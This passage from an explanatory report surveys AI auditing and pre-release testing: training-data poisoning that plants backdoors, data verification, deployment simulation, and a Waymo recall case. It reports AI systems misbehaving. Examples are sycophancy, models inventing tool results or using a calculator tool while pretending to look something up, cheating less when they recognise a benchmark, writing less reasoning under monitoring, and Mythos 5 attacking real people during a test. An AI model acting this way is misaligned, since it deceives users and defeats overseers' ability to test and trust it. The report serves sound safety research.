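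The detection rates at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate are fragile. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1 per cent means a single false alarm. The auditor with every tool except the ability to run code had a detection rate of 4.2 per cent at this level, but 59.5 per cent at the 5 per cent level. One or two unusually high scores for harmless models could account for most of that difference.

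A company would also need people to review the results. Suppose it receives 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are harmful. At the best rate in the table, the auditor would flag about 56 harmful jobs and 999 harmless ones, so about one in 19 flagged jobs would be harmful.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

A customer's fine-tuning dataset is small enough for an auditor to read much of it. Pretraining data is far larger, and attackers can put documents on the public web where developers will collect them.

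*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This kind of hidden response is called a backdoor.

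About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size of model, and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their percentage, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

This makes sampling a poor way to check the data. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion. If ordinary documents are about as long, the dataset contains

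260 billion / 1,680 ≈ 155 million documents

and about one in 620,000 is poisoned. By the rule of three, an inspector would have to read about 1.9 million random documents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. For the smallest model, the number is about 86,000. The inspector's work grows with the dataset, but the attacker's does not.

Developers can filter all the documents automatically. A filter could probably recognise gibberish, but an attacker could try to make the documents look ordinary. As with the sticker on the stop sign, testing the finished model is unlikely to help unless a tester happens to use the right phrase.

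The experiment does not show that an attacker could compromise a commercial model this way. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training after pretraining. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

### Checking that the declared data is the real data

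Outside auditors depend on the developer to give them the right dataset, and a developer with something to hide could give them a different one. Retraining the whole model to check would cost as much as the original training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a cheaper procedure:

1. Before training, the developer runs the dataset through a hash function, which turns it into a short digital fingerprint. The fingerprint, together with a random number that the developer chooses, determines the network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples.
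2. The developer trains the model and saves a copy of its parameters, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. The developer then gives the outsider the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints.
3. The outsider confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question. The outsider also recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it produces the declared starting parameters and data order.
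4. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the outsider takes about 1 per cent of the declared examples and tests whether the model had just learned from them.
5. The outsider looks for sudden changes. The error on held-out text should change smoothly, and the parameters should move by a similar amount in neighbouring stretches.
6. The outsider retrains any suspicious stretches and a few random ones, then compares the results with the declared checkpoints. Small differences are normal, because computer hardware does not reproduce a training run exactly.

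The first step stops the developer from working backwards from the finished model to an innocent dataset, or a convenient starting point, that appears to lead to it. Changing even one bit of the dataset completely changes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the developer could search only by trial and error.

The fourth step works because a language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation as

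memorisation of an example = average error on held-out text − error on that example

Suppose the average error on held-out text stays at 3.0, while the error on one declared example falls from 3.0 to 2.8 during the stretch in which the developer says the model trained on it. The example's memorisation rises from 0 to 0.2. If the model had not trained on that example, its memorisation would probably have stayed near 0.

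The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. The outsider sets a threshold so that 10 per cent of held-out examples show a smaller rise in memorisation. If the developer skipped all the declared data, about 10 per cent of the declared examples should also fall below the threshold. If only 4 per cent do, the developer skipped at most about 40 per cent of the data (4/10).

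### False declarations it catches and misses

Choi and colleagues tried several false declarations, mostly with a small language model of 124 million parameters.

| False declaration | Result |
|---|---|
| Invented checkpoints, made by blending real ones | Caught: the model shows no sign of having just learned the declared data |
| Two separate training runs presented as one, to hide some of the data | Caught: the parameters jump, and memorisation of earlier data suddenly disappears |
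| Less training data than the developer declared | Caught, even when the missing share is small |
| A substantial amount of undeclared data | Caught: the parameters move unusually far, and retraining gives a different result |
| A modest amount of undeclared data in a few stretches | Missed |
| A small direct change to the parameters | Missed |

The memorisation test cannot detect undeclared data, because the outsider does not know which examples to test. The outsider can detect such data only by measuring the size of the parameter changes or by retraining. In the smallest case that Choi and colleagues tested, the developer added undeclared computer code equal to 5 per cent of one of the 18 stretches of training. That is about 0.28 per cent of the whole training run, or about 1,700 times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The procedure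 therefore cannot rule out backdoors, and it cannot yet detect copyright violations.

The procedure also requires a developer to know all the data before training on it. This excludes reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts produce the data during training. Developers of current language models use reinforcement learning extensively, so the procedure could check the pretraining of these models but not all of the later training.

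The new tests would add about 1.3 per cent to the computing needed for training, and retraining two of 18 stretches would add a further 11 per cent or so. The outsider also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, code and parameters. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that such access could raise concerns about security and intellectual property. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer system that both sides trust.

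They offer no proof that the procedure is secure, and new attacks might defeat it. A truthful declaration may also contain poisoned documents the developer does not know about. Even so, the procedure would make large omissions harder to hide and give auditors better grounds for believing they were examining the right data.

### Why good behaviour cannot prove that nothing is hidden

An outsider who has neither the training data nor access to the model's internals can only test its behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such tests cannot show that a hidden property is absent. Suppose a model has a hidden objective but behaves in every test exactly like a model without one. An auditor could not tell from the test results which model produced them.

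As with the attacks on KataGo, a search that finds nothing is informative only if it had some chance of finding the weakness. If a model conceals the weakness perfectly, that chance is zero, and more tests do not help. A model might do this by recognising when it is being tested.

In practice, concealment may be imperfect. The automated auditor in *AuditBench* identified the planted behaviour in about a third of its runs through conversation alone, although all the models had been trained to conceal it. A clean test record is therefore some evidence that a model has no hidden objective. But the success rate varied greatly with the training method, and it can't be measured for an ordinary model, because nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

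Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents. They argue that many now presume evidence that the usual tests cannot provide, such as evidence about hidden objectives. They say that AI systems differ from aircraft and medical devices, whose regulators accept arguments based partly on testing, because engineers understand better how those products fail and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate.

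Their argument applies only to some safety claims, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective or that it does not deceive. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to bound a model's bias or its weakness to specified disturbances. Tests can also show that a model has a particular ability, since one clear demonstration is enough.

For those claims, they want evidence from inside the model, but say the methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. One method is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But in the sandbagging game, the probes correctly identified one sandbagger and also flagged harmless models because of their unusual behaviour.

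A probe can also give consistent results without measuring what the auditor cares about. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose combining three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the network's internal activity, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They think probes and smaller experiments of this kind are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models. They say they would substantially revise their position if trials showed that these methods distinguish safe models from deceptive ones no better than good behavioural tests, or if testers began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone.

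## Language models before release: predicted and actual misbehaviour

Hidden objectives are hard to rule out, but much of what goes wrong with a language model is visible in its behaviour. A model may invent a fact, claim to have finished work it hasn't done, or help with a request it should refuse. Developers can count such failures once people are using the model, but they have to rely on tests when deciding whether to release it. OpenAI has checked how well its tests predicted the failures that occurred after release.

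### An update that looked good in tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. The company's tests on fixed sets of prompts had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no numbers to support their impression. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

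The trial with users was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it counted users' approval in the update's favour, and people often like replies that agree with them. The same kind of approval had helped to make the model sycophantic. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

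### Replaying real conversations

In July 2026, OpenAI researchers published a test of a method that looks for faults in ordinary conversations before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove information that identifies the users. In each one, pick a message from the user, keep everything up to that point and discard the rest.
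2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated auditor over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any important ones to the list.
4. Have another language model check every new reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, check a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

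The method approximates the operational distribution using the previous month's conversations. The approximation is imperfect because the old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and people may use a more capable model for different tasks. The simulation also stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but their estimates did not improve much.

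The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The analysis excluded business customers, software that calls the models directly, users who had not allowed OpenAI to learn from their data, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold in those cases.

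They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. Sycophancy was not a separate category, but two of the 20 come close to it: reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional dependence on the model.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts and scoring rules the day before looking at any results, but after the model was in use. They had registered an earlier set of forecasts before release and then improved the simulation.

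### Prompts chosen because they had caused failures

OpenAI already had a test set called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It publishes the results in each new model's safety report. Such a set is useful for finding faults because almost every prompt in it could plausibly expose one. Williams and colleagues asked whether it could also predict rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use. The set covers nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three changes of model.

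The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common.

| Actual change in the rate | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All comparisons | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the larger actual changes. These matter most, but a developer cannot know before release which rates will change that much, only how large a change the simulation predicts. By the study's rounded figures, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and the actual rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12. This is still a good result, although the sample is small.

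None of the four models produced extremist content in response to the difficult prompts, so the test predicted no change from one model to the next. In real use, the rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. Three of the six large changes the test missed were in this category.

The relation between scores on the difficult prompts and rates in use also varied between models. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content on 15.9 per cent of the relevant prompts and GPT-5.4 on 5.7 per cent, but in real use both did so about 38 or 39 times per 100,000 replies. A new model can improve on the prompts that earlier models failed but stay the same or get worse on the far larger number of prompts outside the set.

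To turn the test scores into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category. If x is the failure rate on the difficult prompts and q is the rate in real use, then

log q = α log x + β

They estimated α and β from the three earlier models and applied the line to GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and some of the predictions were poor. GPT-5.4 never failed on the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation's forecast was 12.0.

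For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than the fitted lines in six of the nine categories, but with the forecasts from before release, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. That probability fell below 1 per cent with the improved simulation, then rose to nearly 5 per cent when the researchers corrected errors they had found after seeing the results.

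### The guess that nothing will change

An even simpler forecast, which needs no simulation, is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Deployment simulation did not beat this forecast on the score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance.

The score is a loss that grows as the actual outcome becomes more surprising under the forecast. If the forecast rate is p and the actual rate is r, the loss per reply is

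−r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

For rates this small, it is very nearly p − r ln p. Using the simulation's forecast p in place of the old model's rate b therefore changes the loss by about

(p − b) − r ln(p/b)

and a negative result favours the simulation. Take the misbehaviour of misstating or inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5.2 had done this in 65.0 of every 100,000 replies, the simulation forecast 198.2 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 206.8. The change in loss, per 100,000 replies, is

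(198.2 − 65.0) − 206.8 × ln(198.2/65.0) ≈ −97.4

In this category, the simulation predicted almost exactly a threefold rise that could not have been foreseen from the old rate. Other categories showed the opposite.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual for GPT-5.4 | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
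| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |

The changes in loss across all 20 categories add up to +64.6, so the simulation did slightly worse than the guess. It had the lower loss in 11 categories, but common misbehaviours contribute most to the total, and one bad forecast, for false statements of fact, was enough to make the total positive.

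The old rate is also a hard prediction to beat when little changes between models, and GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many respects. In the nine categories whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in only three. In the 11 categories that changed more, it was closer in eight. A developer would want to know both numbers, because the old rate is no longer a good guide if something goes wrong in training.

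Forecasts for all three releases were usually roughly correct. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary published a month before the paper, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For an actual rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or about 6.7. However, the same automated graders counted misbehaviour before and after release. If they miss some form of deception both times, the forecast will still look accurate.

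### Calculator hacking

The 21-fold error in the table, 1.7 against 35.2, concerns a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator, then behaved as though it had looked something up. OpenAI's researchers named this calculator hacking and classed it as a form of reward hacking. It gives the user a false account of where an answer came from.

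Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, their automated auditor identified it, so the method would have revealed it before release. Nobody had to think of the behaviour in advance or write a prompt to provoke it. However, the researchers already knew about it by the time they ran the simulation, and it was fairly common, so they treat this only as an encouraging first result.

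The simulation predicted that this behaviour would become much rarer in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the actual rate, so any remaining difference must come from the simulated surroundings and not from a change in what people were asking. The surroundings accounted for most of the largest errors. With perfect surroundings, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's own, which they have since changed.

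After GPT-5.4's release, the auditor looked through about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed it would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times, though calculator hacking is the only evidence for this. A misbehaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5 per cent. Allowing for up to ten new kinds raises the chance of missing at least one to about 5 per cent. If the assumption is right, any unknown misbehaviour is therefore rarer than about one in 35,000 replies, with about 95 per cent confidence.

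### Agents, and auditors without access

Many models now work as agents that edit files and send requests over the internet, and a single task can take hundreds of such steps. Replaying these tasks with a new model on live systems can cause the damage the test is meant to predict, but replaying them on a crude imitation of those systems gives unrealistic results.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They then asked a third model to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. The experiment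 used about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company.

OpenAI's employees did all of this work on OpenAI's models, using conversations that outsiders cannot see, so nobody else can repeat the main experiment. In their favour, the researchers published a result that went against their method and corrected several mistakes, one of which had made the simulation look better than it was.

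Outside researchers can run a less accurate version of this test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. Forecasts from replaying 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported in a companion post that the WildChat replays produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use.

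### When the model recognises the test

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model's awareness of being tested could mislead a tester. The model may appear more honest or cooperative than it would be in use, particularly if it infers that only a safe-looking model will be released, or it may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

Ordinary tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of tests and real conversations and asked it to tell them apart. It classed at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each kind of test as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of the real conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved school assignments or people trying out the model.

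Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2 per cent of cases in one group of tests designed to tempt it into misconduct and 26.8 per cent in another, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It reasoned more broadly about how it was being overseen in 62 and 76 per cent of those tests, and in 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

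Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem because the prompts are real. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same proportion as for real ones, and the rates on the two other measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates. This is probably the method's clearest advantage over hand-written tests, but it holds only for situations that already occur in ordinary use. A tester who wants to know how a model would respond to a chance to steal its own parameters, for example, still has to invent that situation.

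Newer models far more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated. This does not show that the model believed it was being evaluated, and even that belief would not show that it acted differently as a result.

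In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), researchers at OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real tasks. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did change its scores, and a correct description moved them in the opposite direction from a false one. The gap between tests and real tasks was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

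*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the forum writer peralice, describes an informal experiment on a newer model with a more worrying result. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at a task that offered a tempting way to do so. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The writer calls the work tentative, and the comparison uses a single task. The added line also says that the test measures behaviour, not just that the task is a test, which fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding. On these figures, a tester whose task was recognisable as a test would underestimate the cheating rate almost fivefold.

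Anthropic used interpretability tools to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice by the model, and found signs of this in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of whether the model's behaviour got better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without this information, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect.

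A model can also be wrong about being in a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in replays the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that none of it is real.

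Much of this evidence, like some of the counts in deployment simulation, comes from reading a model's written reasoning. For example, Williams and colleagues count a false statement of fact only if the reasoning shows that the model treated it as untrue. A model that wrote down less of its reasoning would score better on this measure without becoming more truthful. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching, and that GPT-6 Astra can solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

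### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says its simulations cannot measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest a version of the importance sampling that Uesato and colleagues used on simulated robots. Another approach is to extrapolate, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has some probability of producing a given harmful reply. A thousand prompts may produce no harmful reply even if one of them is a hundred times more likely to do so than the others. Testers can estimate even very small probabilities, for instance by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful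 text.

The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as the number of prompts grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually dangerous one. Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, to predict how fast. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, the relationship is approximately

−log p = C × n⁻ᵏ

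where testers estimate the constants C and k from the most dangerous prompts in their sample. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻¹² among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁹ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 12 to 9, or by a quarter, and should shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase. For a million prompts it would be

9 × 0.75³ ≈ 3.8

so the worst prompt would produce the harmful reply about once in 6,300 attempts, although the tester had never seen a probability above one in a billion.

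In experiments that included requests for help with dangerous chemistry, forecasts of misbehaviour worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so an attacker who searches for dangerous prompts will find them much sooner than forecast.

OpenAI therefore still considers adversarial testing necessary for rare and severe failures. Williams and colleagues give another reason for it. When a new model can do something its predecessors could not, the old conversations may contain no request that would bring out the new danger, however many are sampled.

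## Robotaxis and school buses: a failure that appeared on the road

A new version of a component can lose an ability that the old one had. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In September 2025, soon after a software release, some of its cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal throughout the United States. By then, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles. The company changed the software within about two months, but the violations continued.

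### How Waymo tests a release

Waymo tests its software on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues at Waymo, describes how the company checks whether a car responds well when somebody else causes a dangerous situation.

The testers take scenarios from records of human crashes, from Waymo's own driving, and from experts' knowledge of the places where the cars will operate. A scenario might be a car running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. The testers can stage a scenario on a closed track, record it with the car's sensors and build a simulation from the recording. Other simulations start from recordings made on public roads or from computer-generated sensor data. The testers can then run new software through the same scenario many times without endangering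 anyone.

Waymo decides whether its software passes by comparing it with NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), a model of an attentive human driver who brakes or steers after a realistic delay. The comparison covers the number of collisions and the risk of serious injury. The software doesn't have to avoid every collision, because some are unavoidable.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) made this comparison using reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with the simulated Waymo replacing the vehicle that had to respond. The model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent.

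Such results become part of a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's safety case, which covers hazards from the system's design, its driving behaviour and the daily running of the service. Waymo revises the safety case as it gains experience with the cars.

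Collision tests are poorly suited to detecting traffic violations in which the car hits no one. A car that drives past a stopped school bus when the road is clear would pass such a test. Testers need separate checks for traffic rules, with an oracle that determines when the car may move again.

### The August 2025 release

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up school buses, public buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it caused no trouble around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software could now classify a car that was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to clear the path while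 the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The recall report doesn't say whether the part that changed was a learned component. It probably was, because Waymo's published research on predicting traffic relies on neural networks.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then went past it. The company found it through its own monitoring. On the same date, somebody filmed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the news coverage led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, to open an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road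 past the extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction before the next regular update. After what it calls successful validation, it updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus.

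### Violations after the fix

On 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo in a letter that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began, or about 1.5 times a week. In the letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers said that five of these violations happened after Waymo assured them on 5 November that a fix was in place. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school.

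Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. That can't explain the later cases. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three more in December and one on 12 January 2026. By mid-January the district's total was 24, according to School Transportation News.

NHTSA was also pressing the company. In an email headed *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, who directs its defects office, asked whether Waymo had stopped driving during school-run hours, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend its service, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. The recall, filed five days later, covered 3,067 vehicles. Its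 remedy was the November update, which every car already had, so the recall did not change how the cars drove.

The best-documented later case had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo approaching an Austin school bus from the opposite direction stopped correctly, before any other car did. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus at the same stop, and nobody was hurt.

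The car stopped correctly and its uncertainty was apparently justified, but a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. A test of the driving software would have missed this failure unless it included assistants who make mistakes. The safety of the service depends on the whole closed loop, including the assistants, the question they see on the screen and how long they have to answer.

NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix, so NHTSA is now asking whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A recall query is not a finding against the company. NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential in its notice (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software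 Fix*, 2026).

The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release had been on most cars for only about two months before the fix, while the later incidents could come from a much longer period, and the fleet had grown. In Austin, the count rose by five in the eight weeks after the district's letter. Allowing for the holidays, that is about one per school week, compared with 1.5 before. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with a fix that removed part of the problem.

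Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, though a citation requires a camera on the bus and someone to review the recording, and schools were closed for part of the period.

### What the tests missed

Neither Waymo's recall report nor the regulators' published notices explain why tests before release did not reveal the fault. The report doesn't give the number of encounters with stopped buses that the August software was tested on, in simulation or on a track, or list the tests engineers ran before they declared the November fix successful. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA told Waymo to describe every relevant test and simulation, the role of remote assistance, and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

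The published description of the fault suggests how a test could have missed it. The rule about priority vehicles had not changed, so engineers might not have thought to test it again, but another part of the software had begun to feed it different predictions. In many of these cases the car slowed or stopped and then set off again, so a simulation that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass.

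There may also have been more than one fault. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company's explanation does not match the videos. In many of them the car does not visibly stop or even slow down for the bus. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from before 15 November. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, but some of these may not have led to a citation, so the gap proves little. Waymo also told an Austin television station that it had collected data with the school district on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that its cars sometimes had trouble recognising the bus's signals.

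Atlanta's figures are less clear. Its school district counted nine violations in a period starting in May 2025, before the August release, according to Education Week (2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, gives six. If any of these violations happened before the release, Waymo's account of the cause is incomplete.

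### Other recalls, and where the cars may drive

Several earlier Waymo faults also each involved one kind of object or situation. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because the software misjudged how a truck towed at an angle would move. In May 2024, a car in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles and changed how the software weighed the damage from hitting such objects. In May 2025, it recalled 1,212 vehicles over 16 collisions since 2022 with chains, gates and similar barriers. None of these collisions injured anyone.

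NHTSA had begun investigating Waymo in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and odd behaviour. It closed the case 14 months later without further action, citing two recalls, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*. Three months after that, it opened the school bus investigation.

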